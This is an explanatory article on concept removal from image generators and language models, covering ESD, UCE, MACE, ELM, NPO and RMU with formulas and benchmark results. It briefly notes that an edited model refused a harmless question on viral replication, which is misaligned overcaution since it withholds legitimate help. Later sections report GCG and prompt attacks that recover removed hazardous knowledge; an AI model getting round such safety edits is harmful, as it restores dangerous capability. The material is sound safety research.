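# Moving concept removal from image generators to language, vision-language, video, world-model and agent systems

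## How a concept is removed from an image generator

Concept removal changes a trained AI model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing, such as a person's face, an artist's style, nudity or a kind of object, but still produces everything else. Papers also call it concept erasure or unlearning. Researchers developed most of the methods on text-to-image generators, especially Stable Diffusion, a family of models with public weights. They have since applied them to models that write text, answer questions about pictures, generate video, simulate environments or control robots.

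A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A weight edit permanently changes some of these numbers. Filters that block unwanted pictures and run-time corrections that steer the model during generation leave the weights unchanged. Once the model file is public, a user who has the code can switch off both safeguards. Retraining on cleaned data avoids that weakness but takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on such data. In the paper's test of 4,703 prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

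A weight edit uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples whose effect should disappear, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For an image generator, each set can be just a list of names. Utility is how well the edited model keeps the abilities it was not meant to lose.

### From noise to picture

A prompt enters the generator as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, which is a separate neural network, converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The sequence of these vectors is the text encoding. A token's vector also depends on other tokens in the prompt, so in "a puppy on a lawn", the vector for "lawn" contains some information about the puppy.

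The picture comes from a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to images and the network learns to predict that noise. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the text encoding, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, the network predicts the noise in the whole image, the program subtracts part of it, and the loop repeats, often about fifty times, until a clean picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran this loop on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion follows that design.

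The prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each layer holds three matrices of weights. The first, $W_Q$, turns every region of the unfinished picture into a query. The other two, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn every token's vector into a key and a value. The layer then computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $d$ the length of the vectors. A region whose query matches the key for "puppy" takes in a large share of the value for "puppy". The output is a weighted mix of the values, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, so the keys settle where a word acts and the values settle what it contributes. The two matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ touch nothing except text. Anyone who wants to change what a word means to the generator, and to leave the rest of its drawing ability alone,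 has an obvious place to start.

Cross-attention by itself often gives a loose match to the prompt, and classifier-free guidance tightens it. Ho and Salimans described the technique in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network both with the prompt and with an empty placeholder in its place, so that the same network can make a prediction of either kind. At every step of generation the program computes both and exaggerates the difference:

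$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)]$$

A guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 moves the picture further towards the prompt than the plain prediction would. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted this mechanism, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training away from the concept

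The bracket in the guidance formula is, in effect, the model's own account of what the concept adds to a picture. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, turns its sign around. The starting point is a new distribution over images,

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

in which an image $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, associates it with the concept $c$. Bayes' rule, together with a standard link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability, converts this wish into a training target:

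$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_{\text{with}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{without}})$$

Here $\epsilon^*_{\text{with}}$ and $\epsilon^*_{\text{without}}$ are the original model's noise predictions for the same noisy image, with and without the concept's name as the prompt. Moving the target away from the concept is called negative guidance, and $\eta$ sets how far it moves. Suppose the original model predicts 1.0 without the concept and 1.4 with it at one point of the image. Ordinary guidance at $\alpha = 7.5$ gives 4.0, while the ESD target at $\eta = 1$ is 0.6, which is below the 1.0 predicted without the concept.

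Training uses two copies of the model and no photographs. The copy being trained produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen original predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. A gradient step moves the trained copy's prediction towards this target. The edit takes a thousand such steps, with one image per step. The forget set is a single phrase, and there is no retain set.

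The effect of the training depends on which weights it changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to an object's appearance whether or not the prompt mentions it. This suits removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never use the word. ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

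A test of ESD-u on ten object classes from the ImageNet photo collection, with one edited model per class, shows its side effects. Before editing, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. After editing, the figure fell to 12.6% for removed classes, but it also fell to 63.2% for the nine classes that should have stayed the same. The classifier still found a church in 54.2% of the pictures after that class was removed, since the edit tended to take away the crosses and leave the building. In the nudity experiment, strengthening the edit by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

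### Unified Concept Editing: solving for new matrices

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that edits a model without training. It computes new weights in closed form, by solving an equation once. UCE builds on ROME and MEMIT, which edit facts in language models, and on TIME, an earlier method that edits cross-attention in image generators.

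UCE redirects the removed concept to an anchor concept, a harmless substitute. For the artist Kelly McKernan the anchor might be "art". Let $E$ be the list of concepts to remove, $P$ the list to protect, $c_i$ and $c_j$ their text encodings, and $W^{\text{old}}$ a key or value matrix. The target output for a removed concept is what the old matrix gives for its anchor, $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}$. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

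$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The first sum penalises any remaining distance between the removed concepts and their anchors. The second penalises movement of the protected ones. This is ordinary least squares, so setting the derivative to zero yields the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

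The same calculation updates every key and value matrix, and the edit takes less than a minute. The second bracket is invertible only if the listed vectors span the space of text encodings. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add one protection term for each coordinate axis.

A case in two dimensions makes the behaviour visible. Let the removed concept be $c = (1, 0)$, the protected concept $p = (0, 1)$, and let $q = (0.8, 0.6)$ be a neighbour that nobody put on either list. The second bracket is $cc^\top + pp^\top$, which is the identity matrix, so the inverse drops out. Subtracting the old matrix from the solution leaves

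$$W - W^{\text{old}} = (v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^\top$$

The change to any vector's output is therefore a fixed shift, $v^* - W^{\text{old}}c$, multiplied by that vector's overlap with $c$. The overlap is 1 for $c$, so its output becomes exactly the anchor's. It is 0 for $p$, whose output does not change. It is 0.8 for the neighbour $q$, which receives 80% of the change made to the removed concept. For example, if the old matrix is the identity and the anchor is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the output for $c$ moves by $(-0.4, 0.8)$ and the output for $q$ by $(-0.32, 0.64)$. If $c$ stands for one Impressionist painter and $q$ for another, removing the first nearly removes the second as well.

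Putting $q$ on the protected list helps only partly. One matrix cannot give all three vectors in the plane their intended outputs, so least squares produces a compromise. The output for $c$ now makes 68% of the intended shift, the output for $q$ still makes 40% of it, and the output for $p$, which had not moved before, moves by 24% in the opposite direction. Real text encodings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more room to meet all the requirements, but the extra terms for the coordinate axes force the same kind of compromise.

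When Gandikota and colleagues removed ten artists, they had to protect at least 500 others to keep the styles of artists on neither list close to the original. They also removed increasing numbers of artists from a list of a thousand and protected the rest. With up to 100 artists removed, the images matched ordinary prompts about as well as before, scoring 30.08 on CLIP, an automatic measure of fit between text and image, compared with 31.32 for the unedited model. With 500 removed, the score was 21.06 and general image quality had collapsed.

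UCE did better than ESD-u at removing single objects on the same ten ImageNet classes. After UCE's edits, 2.6% of the removed class was still recognisable, compared with 79.8% of the other classes. Neither method was given a list of objects to protect in that test. Much of the difference in side effects probably arises because ESD-u changes layers that work on every picture, while UCE changes only how the model reads text.

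### MACE: a closed-form step and adapters

UCE edits the vector for the last token of the concept's name, but by then the text encoder has already spread the concept into the vectors of neighbouring words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *MACE* that Stable Diffusion can still draw a puppy after they replace the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker.

MACE first makes a closed-form edit that changes how the model processes the words around a concept's name. In a prompt about an airplane, those words then produce the keys and values they would have produced if the prompt had said "sky" instead. Next, MACE trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, for each concept while the original weights stay fixed. This training lowers the attention that the concept's name receives in the region where the object appears. It concentrates on the later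 denoising steps, when a generic face turns into a particular person. A second closed-form solution then merges all the adapters into one set of matrices.

The merging matters most at scale. Lu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to keep 100 others. A face detector still recognised 4.31% of the removed faces and 84.56% of the retained ones, against 96.48% and 93.88% before the edit. When they trained without the emphasis on later steps and simply averaged the adapters, the removed faces vanished almost completely, but only 32.16% of the retained ones survived. They also compared the methods on ten everyday object classes, with CLIP as the judge:

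| Method | Removed class still recognised | Its synonyms | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| ESD-x | 26.93% | 31.61% | 97.32% |
| ESD-u | 18.27% | 16.26% | 86.76% |
| UCE | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |

The MACE developers measured these competing methods themselves. The two ESD rows are still informative because they show that the same training target does much less collateral damage when training can change only cross-attention.

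### Where things stand in 2026

Work on closed-form edits has tried to address the compromise in the least-squares solution. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of the 80% effect. If the removed concept and another vector overlap by a certain proportion, measured relative to everything on the two lists, the other vector must move by at least that proportion. Their method first computes an anchor by projecting the removed concept onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, which keeps the required change small. It then allows only changes $\Delta W$ that satisfy $\Delta W\,C_{\text{pres}} = 0$, where the columns of $C_{\text{pres}}$ are the protected encodings. This makes protection a hard constraint and limits the erasure to the remaining directions.

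In the two-dimensional example with only $p$ protected, a given anchor leads to exactly the UCE solution, and $q$ still receives its 80%. With both $p$ and $q$ protected, there is no direction left in which $c$ can move. The method therefore depends on a short, well-chosen list of protected concepts, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using a compact set of related concepts or a truncated version of a longer set.

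Reported results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show 0.8% of removed objects still recognisable after the edit, compared with 7.8% for UCE and 7.2% for ESD. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. The edit took 7.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 minutes for ESD. Protection was still imperfect because the vectors that reach the edited matrices also encode each word's position and its neighbours, which the protected list does not capture. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise attributes imprecise removal to the geometry of additive edits such as UCE. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form update until it reaches a sparse matrix.

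Newer generators are a harder test. FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, processes text and picture tokens together (joint attention) and predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a picture, instead of the noise. Zhang and colleagues moved their edit to the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders. On FLUX, UCE left 23.9% of removed objects recognisable and lost 2.2 points on other classes, while double projections left 1.0% recognisable and lost 0.6 points. They excluded ESD as incompatible with velocities, which was too strict, because *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes an ESD loss rewritten for velocity predictions among its baselines.

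The evidence on removing styles is less settled than the evidence on removing objects. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) report a 67.4% removal rate for UCE on styles in FLUX. But their automatic judge recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited model's pictures, so a model with no edit would score about 68%. Their own method, which replaces the layer between the text encoder and the generator with a trained replica that has separable features, reached 88.6%. They also removed up to ten styles one after another and found that UCE's errors accumulated with each new edit.

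Developers now use concept removal in released products. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a generator with 32 billion weights, describes several rounds of targeted fine-tuning before release, which work partly by "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". The targets are sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. The card doesn't name an algorithm, so it is unknown whether the training resembles ESD. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that this stage cut successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests on the FLUX.2 family and several competitors, using nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded photographs. The tests did not measure how well the suppression survives further fine-tuning by users, and an edited model that resists prompts may still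 contain the concept.

### What the methods take for granted

ESD, UCE and MACE rely on features of image diffusion models that are easy to overlook until a model comes along without them.

| Property | How the image methods use it | How another kind of model may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate entry point for text | UCE and MACE rewrite only the matrices that read the text encoding. | A language model passes every token through the same layers, so no matrix handles the prompt alone. |
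| A prediction of the whole picture at every step | One ESD target shifts the entire image at once. | A generator that emits image tokens in sequence predicts the next piece and builds on the earlier ones. |
| Guidance to reverse | ESD subtracts the prediction without the concept from the prediction with it. | A robot policy may never have learned to act without an instruction, which leaves nothing to subtract. |
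| A single output | A classifier can judge the removal from one finished picture. | A video or a simulated environment unfolds over many frames, and the concept can return in a later one. |
| No memory between uses | Each picture starts from fresh noise and a prompt, so an edit to the weights covers every use. | An agent can read the removed knowledge back from its notes or find it with a search tool. |

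Some image generators already lack some of the items on this list. FLUX has no separate cross-attention for text. FLUX.2 dev also accepts reference pictures, so a user can supply a person's likeness without naming them. Black Forest Labs also trained FLUX.2 dev with guidance distillation, which teaches a model to output the strengthened prediction in one pass. As a result, the pair of predictions that ESD subtracts is no longer readily available.

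## Training a language model away from a concept

Given the tokens so far, $x_{<t}$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token $x_t$. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. Training minimises $-\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, averaged over a large body of text, which raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The model makes no noise prediction that a method like ESD could reverse, and no layer processes only the prompt.

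A subject is also harder to pin down in text than in pictures. UCE can target an artist through the artist's name, but a user can ask a language model for a single fact through a riddle, a piece of code or another language. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 languages. In its experiments, models were taught new material in one language, and the material was then removed in that language. The removal spread unevenly across languages, with the correct answer losing the most probability where teaching had raised it most.

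The edited model must also still be able to write sentences. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) formalizes this requirement by dividing an answer into factual tokens and function tokens. In "The author was born in Lisbon", the probability of the factual token "Lisbon" must fall to at most a small $\epsilon_F$. For function tokens such as "was" and "in", the edited model's loss may exceed the original's by at most a small tolerance $\delta_G$. Fluency also matters for measurement, because a model that can no longer form sentences will fail any test of the removed subject.

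### ELM: a target built from two prefixes

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the idea behind ESD to text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own probabilities to judge whether a passage shows knowledge of a subject. Place the sentence "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" before a passage of advanced virology, and the model finds the passage more probable than it does after a sentence that describes the writer as a novice. If $c_-$ is the expert prefix and $c_+$ the novice prefix, Bayes' rule gives

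$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} \propto \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}$$

The left side measures how much more the text $X$ looks like a novice's work than an expert's. The right side contains only probabilities the model already computes, so ELM needs no separate classifier.

The same ratio, applied to one token at a time, yields the training target. With $P^*$ for the original model's probabilities,

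$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P^*(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^*(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P^*(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

On a log scale, the target is the ordinary prediction minus $\eta$ times the difference between the expert and novice predictions. This resembles ESD, which subtracts the difference between predictions with and without the concept's name. The novice prefix corresponds to ESD's empty prompt.

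Suppose only three tokens could come next: a technical term, an everyday word and a comma. The original model gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The expert prefix changes these to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the novice prefix changes them to 30%, 60% and 10%. At $\eta = 1$, the target probabilities are about 22%, 70% and 9%. The technical term loses more than half its probability, while the comma changes little because it is equally likely after both prefixes.

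The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

Each is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the edited model's distribution matches the one it should imitate.

- **Erasing.** The edited model reads passages about the subject without any prefix, and training moves its predictions towards $P_{\text{target}}$.
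- **Retaining.** On other passages, training holds its predictions to those of the original model.
- **Fluency.** The program takes a prompt about the subject, adds a stock remark that proposes a change of topic, and generates a continuation using the target distribution. It then trains the edited model on the new tokens.

The fluency term covers the case where the model continues its own output, as it must in use, and one odd word leads to another. The erasing term leaves this case out because during erasure the model is always given a human-written passage up to the current token.

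The strength setting that Gandikota and colleagues chose, $\eta = 500$, adds to this problem. Taken literally, an exponent that large puts almost all the target's probability on the single token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio, even if that token does not suit the sentence. They acknowledge that the output sometimes lacks coherence and that the change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

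ELM trains low-rank adapters of rank 4 on layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. Earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in early and middle layers, and in ELM's own tests, editing early layers worked best. Training those layers without the low-rank limit removed slightly more hazardous knowledge, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. When only the adapters were trained, it fell to 56.6%.

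### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest alternative to ELM runs training backwards. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the model's loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

over prompts $x$ and unwanted answers $y$. This quantity has no lower limit. As the probability of an answer approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training never reaches a point where the job is done. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked this out for a simple classifier. Even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, each step still moves the weights by a roughly constant amount.

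In the TOFU test, a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Training with this loss soon reduced the model's general performance to zero, and it produced gibberish. The loss also penalises every token of the unwanted answer, including the function words that the model needs everywhere else.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, replaces the loss with

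$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P^*(y \mid x)}$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and each token in a ten-token answer has become ten times less probable, $r$ is $10^{-10}$ and the weight has fallen to about 0.18. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

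Combined with a loss on the retain set, NPO gave reasonable results on TOFU even when the model had to forget half the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Its gentler loss also helps the model stay fluent. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that after the removal of 5% of the authors from Llama-3.2-1B, NPO scored 8.34 for fluency, compared with 8.67 for the unedited model. Gradient difference, which pairs gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.07.

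### RMU: disturbing the activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) ignores the output and works on activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw one random direction $u$ and keep it fixed. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations $M_\theta(t)$ of a chosen layer towards a scaled copy of that direction. On harmless text, it holds them to the original activations $M^*(t)$. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

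$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|M_\theta(t) - M^*(t)\|^2$$

where $c$ sets the size of the disturbance and $\alpha$ the weight of the protection. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. The later layers then receive vectors unlike anything they saw in training, which makes it hard for them to recover the knowledge.

RMU can also make it hard for models to write coherently. It disturbs the activations for every token in a hazardous passage, including common words like "the", and its loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Gandikota and colleagues measured the size of the activations at each layer. After RMU, the sizes stayed abnormal through to the output. After ELM, they were abnormal in the early layers but returned to normal in the middle ones, which may be why ELM's text is more coherent.

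Damage to nearby knowledge has a similar cause. An introductory question about viruses produces activations that resemble those for a dangerous one, and RMU's retain set, general Wikipedia text, does little to separate the two. Li and colleagues found that RMU largely preserved accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security.

### The WMDP test and ELM's results in 2024

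Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that test precursors or components of dangerous knowledge, and removed the most sensitive ones. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions with four answers each, so random guessing should score about 25%. On 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive, Zephyr-7B scored about the same as on the public ones, both before and after RMU.

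In that first round of tests, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, lowered it only to 59.5% and did far more damage to the model's conversation. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, fell from 7.33 to 1.00 after LLMU, but only to 7.10 after RMU.

ELM's results, also from 2024, cover larger models. The fluency score is reverse perplexity, which measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text that the edited model writes about the removed subject, so lower is better.

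| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Unedited | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
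| Qwen2.5-32B | Unedited | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Unedited | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 7.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, the two methods removed about the same amount, but ELM left the model more fluent. The two largest models stayed fluent even without the fluency term, with a reverse perplexity of 5.1 on Qwen2.5-32B and 4.3 on Llama-3-70B. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models separate expert from novice text more precisely.

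However, reverse perplexity is a weak measure of quality. Predictable text scores well even if it is repetitive, and text can read smoothly without answering the question. When the edited Zephyr-7B was asked about a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus, its answer drifted to computer viruses and a video game.

They also removed the fictional world of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B Chat. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. With RMU, accuracy on the same Harry Potter questions was 51.0%, although they caution that a more thorough search for settings might have improved RMU's result.

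Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) was used to test resistance to adversarial prompts. It automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. GCG made the unedited models comply within 200 steps, but more than 5,000 steps against ELM produced no hazardous answer. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the replies were often incoherent and the attack covered only individual prompts.

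### ELM among newer methods

Later comparisons are less favourable. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, tried 200 settings for each method. Their own method, CRISP, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. It finds features that are active on hazardous text but not on harmless text, and trains adapters to suppress them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with fluency on a scale from 0 to 2:

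| Method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | Fluency, biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Fluency, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 | 41.0% | 1.27 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 0.25 | 30.8% | 0.99 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 | 33.7% | 0.68 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 | 29.4% | 1.14 |

ELM came last on biology by every measure but beat RMU on cybersecurity in both removal and fluency. Another language model scored fluency on harmless prompts about the same field. When given the opening of a sentence about how viruses replicate, the ELM-edited model refused to discuss the topic. Ashuach and colleagues chose the best settings by removal, ordinary subject knowledge and MMLU, but not fluency. Including fluency in the search might have improved ELM's results.

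*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, applying twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It measures multiple-choice accuracy and also how often the model's free-form replies to WMDP questions contain the correct answer. The free-form replies contained the correct answer 70% of the time for the unedited model, 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

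NPO's figure is misleading because the method appears to have damaged the model generally. In one example, the NPO model answered a question by repeating a meaningless string, and NPO had pushed all four answer options to similarly low values. The model's MMLU accuracy was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU. NPO's good fluency on TOFU is consistent with this because forgetting ten invented authors is a much smaller task than forgetting part of biology.

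RMU scored 27% on WMDP in Fan and colleagues' study, far below the 46.2% it scored on the same model in ELM's 2024 comparison. ELM's apparent lead in that comparison was probably due in large part to RMU's settings, which Gandikota and colleagues had carried over from the base version of Llama. ELM's poor result in the later study may likewise be due in large part to its training setup. Fan and colleagues trained each method for 125 steps with four examples per step, so ELM saw at most 500 examples, whereas the original experiments drew on 5,000 biology texts.

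They ranked RMU as the best compromise between removal and retained ability. They also found that ELM had almost no resistance to adversarial prompts generated with a stronger version of GCG. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) likewise changed the prompt to recover some of the knowledge that ELM had removed.

RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports that its new method has lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions and slightly higher MMLU scores, on both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

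Some newer language models can make both of the predictions that ESD needs. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made up of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can also make a prediction with the prompt blanked out. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains the answer to a forbidden question towards that promptless prediction. This is ESD's target with $\eta = 0$, since it goes no further than the prediction without the concept. On two such models, LLaDA and Dream, this balanced forgetting and retention better than methods designed for ordinary language models. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead makes the model usually return an empty answer, which the surrounding software can replace with a fixed message. An empty answer avoids gibberish but gives up fluent conversation about the subject.

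### Choosing the description, the strength and the retained text

Describing the subject means choosing the texts in the forget set and, for ELM, the two prefixes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability such as expert virology may come from training documents that nobody can list. A convenient collection of papers can therefore miss part of it. If the description is too narrow, the model still answers correctly when someone rewords or translates the question. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM only in English, so their results don't cover translated questions. If the description is too broad, the model fails on or deflects harmless questions, as ELM did with viral replication. A useful test set therefore contains reworded hazardous questions and ordinary questions from the same field.

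The strength of an edit depends on $\eta$ and the loss weights in ELM, on $\beta$ in NPO, and on $c$ and $\alpha$ in RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes two ways an edit can fail. A "no-op" edit leaves the model essentially unchanged, while a "globally destructive" edit damages all text alike. In one experiment on news articles, all four versions of RMU were no-ops.

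In ELM's tests on Llama-3-8B, raising the weight of the erasing term from 0.5 to 1.5 cut multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology from 43% to 34%, and raising it further to 2.0 brought no gain. Removing the fluency term lowered accuracy to 28%, close to chance, but raised reverse perplexity from 7.9 to 22.3. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would have favored this version, even though its text was much less fluent.

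*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) proposes a single score for comparing settings. The score multiplies removal by retained utility, after adjusting both so that random guessing counts as zero where the test is multiple choice. An edit that reduces general knowledge to the level of guessing therefore scores zero, no matter how much it removes. Free-form answers still need a separate check, because multiple-choice accuracy can stay reasonably high while the model's writing becomes incoherent.

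The retain data determines which knowledge the edit protects. Without the retaining term, ELM reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy to 23.6%, slightly below chance. General text prevents that collapse but doesn't protect subjects close to the removed one, so overall MMLU accuracy can stay high while accuracy in virology or computer security drops sharply. Harmless text from the same field protects these subjects better in principle, but it can reteach the model what training on the forget set removes. Li and colleagues collected such text for biology and cybersecurity but used Wikipedia instead, because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common.

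## Editing the parameters where a language model stores a concept

With ELM and RMU, the developer picks a few layers, and training determines which weights in those layers change. Direct editing first locates the weights that store the concept, then computes new values for them. UCE can skip the search because Stable Diffusion has matrices that process only text. Language models have no equivalent, and most methods for editing them instead change the feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many researchers regard as the model's store of facts.

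### Facts as keys and values

Each block of a language model contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector $x$ separately. The MLP layer has thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with a pattern in its input weights, which gives an activation $k_i$, and then adds its output vector $v_i$ in proportion to that activation:

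$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i k_i v_i = Wk$$

The columns of $W$ are the output vectors. If a neuron responds to text about golf and its output vector makes the word "birdie" more likely, the neuron works like an entry in a lookup table.

Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this view in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Their test, causal tracing, takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and disturbs the vectors for the subject until the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones recover it. The states that mattered most were outputs of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and edits also worked best there.

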